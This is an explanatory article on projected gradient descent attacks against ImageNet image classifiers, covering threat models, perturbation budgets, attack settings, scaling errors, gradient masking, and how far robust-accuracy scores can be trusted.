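# Projected gradient descent attacks on ImageNet and the negative correlation between adversarial robustness and capability

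## What are adversarial examples, and what is measured on ImageNet?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. In a typical example from MIT lecture notes, a neural network classifies a photograph of a pig as an airliner after someone adds noise too faint for the eye to notice. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such inputs. Researchers commonly test it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that alters an image in many small steps. They often run these tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

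### ImageNet and its classifiers

ImageNet dates from 2009 and consists of photographs from the web, sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. The name now covers two datasets (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). The full collection holds over 14 million images in 21,841 categories. Papers on robustness normally use the smaller ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. ImageNet-1k comes from a recognition contest that ran every year from 2010 and drew more than fifty institutions (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The organisers did not release the test labels, so researchers report accuracy on the validation images.

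Those labels are not perfect. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found tigers labelled "tiger cat", and separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook" whose definitions overlap. They estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from more than one class, although only one label counts as correct. A reasonable answer can therefore be counted as wrong. This matters most when accuracy is high, because a one-point difference between two models may then have little to do with how well either recognises objects.

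An ImageNet classifier takes in the colour values of an image and puts out 1,000 numbers, one per class. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The output numbers are the logits, *z*₁ to *z*₁₀₀₀. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

*p*_c = exp(*z*_c) / Σ_k exp(*z*_k)

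The model predicts the class with the highest probability. Researchers grade the prediction with the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*_y, where *p*_y is the probability the model gives the correct class *y*. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Training lowers this loss by adjusting the network's weights. It uses the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which contains 150,528 rates, one for each colour value. If a rate is positive, raising that colour value slightly will raise the loss, and if it is negative, lowering the value slightly will. The attacker can therefore use the gradient to make the model more wrong. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes this gradient with little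 computation.

### The discovery, and the linear explanation

The phenomenon in deep networks, and the name, go back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image *x*, chose a wrong label *l*, and looked for the smallest change *r* that would make the network answer *l*:

minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every value of *x* + *r* between 0 and 1.

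An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an optimiser that balanced the size of the change against the loss for the label *l*. For every network and every sample they studied, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. They altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, classified them as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

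Szegedy and colleagues found that networks were far more sensitive to adversarial changes than to random noise on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on entirely separate images, so they were not an accident of one training run. The rate at which they did so in the MNIST tests ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

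Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as rare "pockets" that random sampling would seldom hit. A simpler account came a year later from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Consider a model that computes a plain weighted sum of its inputs, **w** · **x**. An attacker adds a perturbation **η**, none of whose entries may exceed ε in size. The sum then changes by **w** · **η**, and the attacker gets the largest change by moving every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If there are *n* inputs and the weights have an average magnitude of *m*, the sum grows by

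ε × *m* × *n*.

The limit on each input does not depend on *n*, but the effect on the output grows in proportion to *n*. With 150,528 inputs, weights of magnitude 0.01 and an ε of 8/255 (about 0.031), the sum shifts by about 47, though no colour value moves by more than about 3% of its range. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the effects would cancel out, and the typical shift would be about 0.12. This is why noise has much less effect than a directed change of the same size.

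Deep networks are not linear, of course. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough, because designers choose components that behave in nearly linear ways, which makes networks easier to train. Near a given image the loss should then behave roughly like a weighted sum, with the gradient in the place of the weights. The best perturbation under that approximation is

**η** = ε × sign(∇ₓ*L*),

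where ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. They named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs a single gradient computation, and on an ImageNet photograph an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time. PGD builds on the same idea but takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each one.

The success of such a crude method is decent evidence for the linear view, but it does not settle the matter. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) cites several later attempts at an explanation. Still, the linear view is enough to understand what PGD does. It makes many tiny changes, each in the direction the gradient indicates, and their effects add up.

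### Threat models and budgets

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which sets out what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

Attacks can be untargeted or targeted. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier's answer differs from the true label, *C*(*x*ᵃᵈᵛ) ≠ *y*, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the answer is a particular class that the attacker has chosen, *C*(*x*ᵃᵈᵛ) = *y*\*. The 2013 attacks that made a classifier label images as ostriches were targeted. The difference is considerable on ImageNet, where dog breeds make up more than a tenth of the dataset and an untargeted attack may only need to change the answer from one breed to a similar one.

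Attackers are usually assumed to have white-box access, meaning that they know the model completely, including its weights, and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. Few real attackers have white-box access, but Carlini and colleagues defend the assumption with a principle from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. They also note that a model that withstands white-box attacks will withstand black-box ones, but the converse does not hold. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds the practical reason that white-box access allows the strongest attacks, and so the most accurate measurement of a defence.

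The attacker's capability is a matter of how far the image may change. Researchers express it as a perturbation budget, ε, together with a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of the change δ:

- Under the L∞ norm, the size of δ is the largest change to any single colour value. With a budget of ε, the attacker may alter every value in the image, but none by more than ε.
- Under the L2 norm, the size is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σδᵢ²). The attacker may change a few values a lot or many values a little.

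L∞ budgets are usually written as fractions of 255 because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each value up or down by at most eight steps. L2 and L∞ budgets are not directly comparable. If each of 150,528 values moves by 8/255, the L2 size of the change is about 12.

Researchers choose budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same, and the usual budget differs between datasets. RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain very small images, and 4/255 for ImageNet. An ImageNet test at 8/255 therefore gives the attacker twice the usual budget.

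Real attackers are not restricted to small pixel changes. They can rotate an image, put a sticker on an object or submit a different picture altogether. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models are "highly limited" and do not match real threats well. They argue that the budget nevertheless makes robustness precise enough to measure, and that a model that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attacks. A good score under an L∞ budget is therefore necessary but not sufficient for broader robustness.

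### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing this exactly is infeasible at scale, and Croce and colleagues note that it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly, so a reported robust accuracy is always specific to an attack and a budget. This figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better search may find a perturbation that PGD missed. If the attack is poorly tuned, the model will appear more robust than it is.

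Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. An attacker can leave the image unchanged under any budget, so an image that the model already misclassifies also counts as a failure under attack.

Most models that reach a respectable robust accuracy do so through adversarial training, in which the developer generates new attacks on the training images at each step and trains the network to label the attacked images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step method, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argued for doing it with PGD.

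*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models on RobustBench. Their clean accuracy averages 73.12%, and their robust accuracy at 4/255 averages 46.69% under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that is stronger than plain PGD. The best standard model (one trained without adversarial examples) has a clean accuracy of 91.0%. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, design and training data as well as in adversarial training.

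### A negative correlation

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the Center for AI Safety, measured whether more capable models resist attack better. Its wider concern was that many AI safety benchmarks might actually measure general capability, so that developers could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. For image classifiers, the study used clean accuracy on ImageNet as the measure of capability and compared it with robustness to PGD at 8/255 across 63 models that the paper describes as adversarially trained. The rank correlation between the two was −41.8%.

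A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same models. It is 100% if the orderings agree exactly and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. A correlation of −41.8% means that PGD tended to fool models with higher ImageNet accuracy more often, though there were many exceptions. Ren and colleagues concluded that robustness to PGD is distinct from capability. Their result also seems to weaken an argument they list against robustness research, that small pixel changes will stop fooling sufficiently intelligent systems even if no one works on the problem.

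The negative correlation is surprising because robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. A weak classifier must therefore do badly under attack, which by itself should push the correlation upwards. Some other factor in these 63 models outweighs this effect.

A single negative correlation between robustness and capability, measured across one set of models, is compatible with several explanations. Whatever makes a network more accurate on ordinary photographs may also make it easier to fool. Alternatively, adversarial training may make networks more robust but less accurate, which would affect only developers who choose to use it. It is also possible that the correlation is negative mainly because of which models were selected, and that a different selection might make it positive.

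## How is a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 run?

These explanations all concern a model's accuracy under PGD at 8/255. To measure it, an evaluator searches for an altered version of each test image that the model misclassifies, changing no colour value by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. Each colour value can take up to 17 whole-number settings within that limit, and an image has 150,528 colour values, so the number of candidates has about 185,000 digits. That is too many to try them all, so PGD uses the gradient to search among them.

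### Climbing the loss inside a box

The attack turns the search into a maximisation problem. For an image *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ *x*ᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every colour value *i*.

Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, formulate the problem with the same two constraints. The first is the budget. The images that satisfy it make up the "ε-ball", which under the L∞ norm is a box centred on the original image. The second constraint keeps every pixel between black and full intensity, so that the result is a valid image.

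The attacker wants a wrong answer but uses a high loss as a proxy, because the loss changes smoothly almost everywhere and so has a gradient to follow. The predicted class can't guide the search because it stays the same under most tiny changes to the image and then jumps.

Suppose the attacker can change each colour value by at most α in one small step. Near the current image, the loss is approximately linear in the colour values, with the entries of the gradient *g* as weights. Because the limit applies to each colour value separately, the best step is α × sign(*g*), which raises the loss by about α Σ|*g*ᵢ|.

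The step keeps only the sign of each *g*ᵢ because an L∞ limit applies to each colour value separately. Moving one value doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so even a value with hardly any effect on the loss should move the full distance. An L2 limit applies to the combined size of all the changes, so the attacker should make the largest changes where the gradient is large. The best L2 step is proportional to the gradient itself, α*g*/‖*g*‖₂, which is the form that *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues) gives for L2 attacks.

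After a step, some colour values may lie outside the box. Projection replaces the image with the nearest one inside it. The squared distance between two images is a sum with one term per colour value, so projection can again treat each value separately. It clips the values, lowering any that are above their upper limit to that limit and raising any that are below their lower limit to that limit. Values already within their limits don't change. Clipping takes almost no computation.

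The attack increases the loss, so the word "descent" in its name is a little misleading. It is equivalent to gradient descent on the negative of the loss.

### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses the whole budget in a single step, α = ε. But on a deep network, the gradient gives a good approximation of the loss only near the original image, and a full step can go too far for the approximation to hold.

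To measure how much this matters, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images on Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, with budgets from 2/255 to 128/255. FGSM roughly halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but accuracy then stayed about the same until the budget reached 32/255. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) puts the error rate under FGSM on ImageNet at about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. In a linear network, a budget sixteen times as large would change the outputs sixteen times as much. The single direction that FGSM computes at the start evidently stops being a good one after a short distance.

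The remedy of Kurakin and colleagues was to take many small steps and compute a new gradient before each. They named this the basic iterative method:

*x*₀ = *x*, *x*ₜ₊₁ = Clip(*x*ₜ + α × sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*))).

"Adversarial examples in the physical world" used a step of α = 1 on the 0–255 scale. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8. This heuristic allowed enough steps for a colour value to reach the limit of the budget while keeping the computation manageable. For every budget below 48/255, the iterated attack reduced accuracy more than FGSM did. It also distorted the image less, because large FGSM steps add heavy noise that eventually makes the image unrecognisable to people too.

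A targeted version of the attack lowers the loss for the class that the network rates least probable, so it has to make the network classify a photo of a dog as something like an aeroplane.

The basic iterative method always starts from the unaltered image, so it follows a single path. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Aleksander Mądry and his co-authors, instead starts the attack from a random point in the box and repeats it from several such points. Today, people usually mean this version when they say PGD.

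Random restarts can also test whether the search tends to get stuck. A deep network's loss has many separate peaks inside the box, and gradient steps could easily end on a low one. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended on peaks that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The paper therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better perturbations than PGD does, though it conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. The result may not carry over fully to ImageNet, because the box around an ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many dimensions as the box around a CIFAR-10 image.

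### The algorithm

In full, an untargeted L∞ attack on one image goes as follows.

1. **Preprocess.** Resize the photograph, crop it to the model's input size and scale the colour values to lie between 0 and 1.
2. **Start at random.** Add to each colour value a random number drawn uniformly from −ε to +ε, and clip the result to between 0 and 1.
3. **Compute the gradient.** Run the model forwards to get the loss for the correct label, then run backpropagation to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
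4. **Step.** Raise each colour value by α where its gradient is positive and lower it by α where its gradient is negative.
5. **Clip to the budget.** Bring back any value that is more than ε away from the original image.
6. **Clip to valid pixels.** Raise any value below 0 to 0 and lower any value above 1 to 1.
7. **Repeat** steps 3 to 6 for the chosen number of iterations.
8. **Score.** Run the model on the altered image. If the answer is wrong, the image counts as a failure. If it is right and restarts remain, return to step 2.

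*Torchattacks* (2020), a widely available library of attacks, has a setting for each of the four main choices: the budget, the step size, the number of steps and whether to start at random.

The budget applies to the preprocessed image that the model receives, not the original photograph. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for training and testing robust vision models, resizes each test image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. The example command in thu-ml's *Attacking Image Classification Models*, the guide to another toolkit, uses the same proportion, a crop of 0.875. The attack starts after the crop, so resizing cannot blur the perturbation.

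Step 3 takes the most compute. A 20-step attack on the 50,000 validation images requires 20 × 50,000 = 1,000,000 forward and backward passes for each model, while measuring ordinary accuracy requires 50,000 forward passes. With 100 steps and five restarts, the attack requires 25 million forward and backward passes. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) ran 20-step PGD on all 50,000 images for 36 adversarially trained networks at five budgets, a total of 180 million forward and backward passes.

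An evaluator can reduce computation by skipping images that the model misclassifies without any attack, and by stopping on each image as soon as one perturbation succeeds. Many also use fewer images. Mao and colleagues, for example, test on a set of 5,000 supplied by RobustBench. A sample of that size has a margin of error of up to about 1.4 percentage points either way, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

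### Three colour values by hand

This example uses three colour values from an image, 128, 3 and 250 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of ε = 8 and a step size of α = 2. The budget alone would let them range from 120 to 136, from −5 to 11 and from 242 to 258, but pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, so the last two ranges shrink to 0 to 11 and 242 to 255. The random start adds +5, −1 and +4, and the table shows the gradient signs at each step. An arrow marks a value that clipping has changed.

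| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 128 | 3 | 250 |
| Allowed range | 120 to 136 | 0 to 11 | 242 to 255 |
| Random start | 133 | 2 | 254 |
| Step 1 (signs +, −, +) | 135 | 0 | 256 → 255 |
| Step 2 (signs +, −, +) | 137 → 136 | −2 → 0 | 257 → 255 |
| Step 3 (signs +, +, +) | 138 → 136 | 2 | 257 → 255 |
| Step 4 (signs +, +, −) | 138 → 136 | 4 | 253 |

The budget limits the first value. At step 2 it reaches 137, nine above the original, so clipping returns it to 136. The other two values leave the valid range before they exceed the budget. For example, 256 is only six above 250, but an image cannot contain it. Kurakin and colleagues combine both clips in one formula, which for the first value at step 2 gives min{255, 128 + 8, max{0, 128 − 8, 137}} = 136.

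FGSM would have moved each value by 8 in a single step. If the signs at the original image were +, − and +, it would have ended at 136, 0 and 255. PGD starts in the same directions but later reverses direction on the second and third values, because changes elsewhere in the image have altered how those two affect the loss. A real attack adjusts 150,528 values at once.

### Choices that change the result

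Ren and colleagues used a budget of 8/255. The attack's strength also depends on the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts and the loss, all of which the evaluator has to choose. Nearly all the published comparisons of these choices use CIFAR-10 or MNIST, where such experiments take little compute.

**Number of steps.** Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy, using a budget of 8/255 and PGD steps of 2/255. FGSM reduced accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%. Further steps usually lower accuracy much less. For another CIFAR-10 network, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that increasing the steps to 100 lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports only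 a marginal drop in accuracy between 100 and 1,000 steps.

Carlini and colleagues' rule of thumb is that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations with steps of 1/255. They recommend checking this by doubling the number of steps. If accuracy drops further, the first attack was too short. They also see no good reason to stop early for the sake of realism, since almost any real attacker who could run 100 iterations could also run 1,000.

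A colour value can move at most the step size α times the number of steps, which happens if its gradient sign never changes. A value that starts at one edge of its range must move 2ε to reach the other edge, so an attack with a smaller maximum cannot reach every part of the box from every random start.

Conventions for the step size differ a good deal. Awad and colleagues give ε divided by the number of steps as the general setting. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) used 2ε/40 with 40 steps, and Dong and colleagues used 0.15ε with 20 steps for most of their white-box attacks. The adversarial training paper *MemLoss* (2025) tests its CIFAR-10 models with 40 steps of 0.01 and five restarts. The table applies each rule to a budget of 8/255.

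| Settings from | Steps | Step size (0–255 scale) | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | 20 | 0.4 | 1ε |
| Kurakin and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 1.25ε |
| *Attacking the Madry Defense Model* | 40 | 0.4 | 2ε |
| Dong and colleagues | 20 | 1.2 | 3ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 | 20 | 2 | 5ε |
| *MemLoss* | 40 | 2.55 | 12.75ε |

The shortest reach suits an attack that starts from the unaltered image, as Awad and colleagues' does, but even then a colour value gets to the edge of its range only if every step points the same way. Steps can also be too long. With α = 8, each step would move a value by half the width of its range, so it could never settle on anything in between. *ME-Net* (2019) compared three step sizes on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps and found that smaller ones, such as 2/255, made the attack stronger. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tried 0.005,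 0.01 and 0.02 and chose 0.01, which is about 2.6 on the 0–255 scale.

The step size can instead adapt during the attack. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) starts with a step of 2ε and halves it at set checkpoints if too few recent steps have raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. It takes this rule from a variant of PGD used in AutoAttack.

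With several restarts, an image counts as robust only if every run fails, so adding restarts can lower a model's score but never raise it. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy with 40 steps and one start, 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 starts, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* uses a stricter test that checks for a misclassification at every step of every run.

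Restarts can lower accuracy more than extra steps do. The CIFAR-10 network that lost 0.2 points when the attack grew to 100 steps fell to 52.9% when an outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts. He used only 1,000 test images, so that figure is uncertain by about three points either way, but the drop is probably real. Repeated attacks can mislead when a defence adds randomness to the model. If the model's answers vary from run to run, even an unaltered image will eventually be misclassified, so a long series of attacks will exaggerate the model's weakness.

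Cross-entropy is the usual loss, but it depends only on the probability of the correct class, so a failed attack can have a higher loss than a successful one. For example, a perturbation that leaves the correct class at 40% and the runner-up at 30% has a loss of 0.92, although the model is still right. Another that leaves the correct class at 45% and a wrong class at 50% has a loss of only 0.80, although the attack has succeeded. An evaluator who keeps the perturbation with the highest loss, as Gupta and colleagues do, would discard the successful one.

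A margin loss avoids the problem by comparing the logits directly:

max over *c* ≠ *y* of *z*_c, minus *z*_y.

The margin loss, often called the CW loss after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is negative while the model is right and reaches zero when a wrong class's score equals the correct class's. The attack therefore succeeds when the loss stops being negative. This loss also keeps a useful gradient when the model is extremely confident, whereas the cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero and can be rounded to exactly zero, which is one cause of gradient masking.

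The two losses give similar results on well-behaved networks. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues measured 46.8% accuracy under attack with 30 steps on the margin loss, and 45.8% with 20 steps on cross-entropy. *MemLoss* uses both losses, which is sensible because an evaluator cannot know in advance which will work better on a given model.

On these small images, weak attack settings typically add a few points to a model's score. A rank correlation would still hold if every model gained equally, because the order would stay the same, but not if the extra points went mainly to one kind of model.

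### The scaling error

Other mistakes can change the strength of the attack several times over, and the most common concerns units. Most ImageNet classifiers first rescale colour values that lie between 0 and 1. They subtract each colour channel's average over the training images and divide by its standard deviation, which is 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. The division also increases distances, so a change of 8/255, or 0.031, becomes 0.031/0.225, about 0.14.

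An evaluator who applies an ε of 0.031 to normalised values runs a much weaker attack than intended. In ordinary pixel units, the budget is 0.031 × 0.225, or about 1.8/255. The opposite mistake, applying an ε of 0.14 to unnormalised values, gives a budget of nearly 36/255. Neither mistake produces an error message, and the steps still point in the right direction because dividing a gradient by a positive number does not change its sign. The step size and the valid range need the same conversion as ε. After normalisation, the red channel runs from about −2.1 to 2.2, so clipping it to between 0 and 1 would badly distort the image.

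Awad and colleagues encountered a more extreme case in TensorFlow, a software library in which some networks include their own preprocessing and others require the user to do it. MobileNet, a compact network, requires the user to do it and expects values between −1 and 1. An ε of 1 on that scale equals about 128 on the 0–255 scale, which is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey. They inserted a preprocessing layer into every network that lacked one, so that all attacks used the same units. This is the safest approach because the attacker then works on plain pixel values and backpropagation accounts for the conversion.

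The same issue arises when reading older papers. An ε of 0.007 was enough to fool GoogLeNet. Goodfellow and colleagues note that this corresponded to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image on GoogLeNet's own scale, which is one brightness level. If colour values ran from 0 to 1, it would be almost two levels.

### What a budget of 8/255 means

If all 224 × 224 × 3 colour values move by the full 8/255, the L2 length of the perturbation is

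√(150,528 × (8/255)²) = 388.0 × 0.03137 ≈ 12.2.

That is the distance from the centre of the box to a corner. PGD perturbations tend to end fairly close to a corner, because a colour value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches its limit and stays there. The random start is typically about 7.0 from the original image, since the squares of uniform random numbers between −ε and ε average ε²/3.

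Whether people can see such a change depends on the image, since it is easier to see in a smooth area such as a clear sky than in grass or fur. Kurakin and colleagues limited their later experiments to budgets of 16/255 or less, on the grounds that people perceive such perturbations only as slight noise, if at all, and 8/255 is half that limit.

Engineers measure visibility more formally with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the full brightness range with the typical size of the change, so a higher PSNR means a fainter change. A perturbation that moves every value by 8/255 has a PSNR of 30 decibels. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) attacked models with 30 steps of PGD at 8/255 but also required a PSNR of at least 40 decibels. That limits the typical change to about 2.6 levels, or an L2 length of 3.9, so its attacks used less than a third of the L2 length that the 8/255 budget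 alone would allow.

ImageNet work has never had a standard budget. Awad and colleagues still used the 2016 limit of 16/255 in 2025, to test whether attacks made on one network also fool others. Leaderboards have moved to smaller budgets, such as RobustBench's 4/255 for ImageNet, although CIFAR-10 remains at 8/255. These numbers are conventions, but image size gives a reason to use a smaller budget on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and changing each of them by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of 1.7, compared with 12.2 on ImageNet. An ImageNet attacker has 49 times as many values to adjust and can therefore do more with the same limit on each, though the comparison is loose because the networks differ too.

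Difficulty is a second reason. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, so models have less room for error, and at large budgets even adversarially trained ones score so low that ranking them is not very informative. For example, Awad and colleagues trained 36 networks at a budget of 2/255. Their ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, classified 60.6% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 45.3% at a budget of 1/255, 31.5% at 2/255, 20.6% at 3/255, 13.2% at 4/255 and 8.2% at 5/255. None of the 36 networks exceeded 13% accuracy at 5/255. They would presumably be close to zero at 8/255, so a test at that budget mainly favors models with much stronger robustness training.

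### Standard models under PGD

Models without any such training do worse still. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tested six standard ImageNet networks trained mostly on unlabelled images. Their clean accuracy ranged from 73% to 78%. Their accuracy under PGD varied widely across the five configurations tested. In the mildest, it ranged from 26% to 58%. In the harshest, the best network scored 8.6% and the other five scored 1.1% or less.

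*Beyond Classification* (2025) tested the small version of DINOv2, a widely used image model that also learned without labels. The model handled blurring, JPEG compression, mirroring and the removal of colour well, but plain PGD severely damaged its performance on every measure. *Robustness Tokens* attacked DINOv2 at 8/255 and describes it as "extremely vulnerable". Without using class labels, the attack pushed the model's internal description of the image as far as possible from the original one, which ruins any task that relies on that description.

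*Dithering Defense* (2026) reports results for three versions of DINOv2 at a budget of only 3/255. The models had to find photographs of the same Oxford building in a collection, and were scored by mean average precision, where 100% is perfect. The largest version scored 88.9% on unaltered images. Under PGD and two related attacks, all three fell below 1.6%, so the largest gained no protection from having 14 times as many parameters as the smallest.

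Every perturbation within 3/255 is also within 8/255, so an attack with the larger budget can do at least as much damage to these models. The retrieval task depends on the same internal description as classification, so a standard ImageNet classifier should also score close to zero under a well-run attack at 8/255. Adversarially trained models do much better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, with an accuracy of 78.8% on clean images and 61.7% under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. Its clean accuracy is about the same as that of the best of the six standard networks. PGD at 8/255 would therefore easily distinguish such a model from a standard one, but it could hardly rank the standard models among themselves.

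## How far can a PGD score be trusted?

The near-zero scores of standard models are easy to believe, because every failure comes with an altered image that anyone can test on the model. High scores are harder to trust, because accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. It counts an image as robust whenever the search fails to find an adversarial example, even if one exists. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one.

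A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer. Croce and colleagues note that such proofs often underestimate robustness significantly, especially for models that were not trained with them in mind. The lower bound can still be close to the upper bound that attacks provide. One MNIST network has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. The attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reduce its measured accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. The network's developers had reported 96.38%. ImageNet scores normally come from attacks alone, without a proven lower bound.

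### What random restarts show

The best evidence for PGD is an experiment in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, in which 100,000 random starts per image all ended at similar losses. The end points lay in directions nearly at right angles to one another, so the runs were not all reaching the same maximum. If one start in 10,000 had led to a much higher loss, 100,000 runs would almost certainly have found it.

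But every run used the same network, loss and step rule, so anything that makes one run fail can make them all fail, and their results will still agree.

For the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released, the conjecture that PGD is close to the best gradient attack has held up fairly well. Croce and Hein's attacks lowered its robust accuracy from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. But PGD can stop improving before it has found all of a network's failures, so running more steps doesn't guarantee a reliable score. The CIFAR-10 model in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* barely lost accuracy when the PGD attack grew to 100 steps, yet Croce and Hein's attacks reduced its robust accuracy from 57.2% to 54.92%.

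### Gradient masking

PGD can also fail completely. Gradient masking is a state in which a model's gradients do not lead the attack to adversarial examples, although these exist. The simplest cause is overconfidence. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels is

∇*L* = −(1 − *p*_y)∇*z*_y + Σ_{i≠y} *p*ᵢ∇*z*ᵢ,

so each logit's gradient counts in proportion to a probability. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 10 logits. The runner-up then has a probability of about 0.00005 and the gradient is tiny. This does no harm to an L∞ attack, which uses only the signs.

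Multiplying every logit by 20 keeps the classes in the same order for every image, so the model gives the same answers and its true robustness does not change. But the top class's lead is now 200 logits, and the runner-up's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the number format used by most networks rounds to zero. Every term of the gradient then becomes zero, so PGD has no gradient sign to follow and stays at its starting point.

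Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and an improved version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss only reduced its accuracy to 79.67%. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work much better, and the full set of attacks reduced accuracy to 40.22%.

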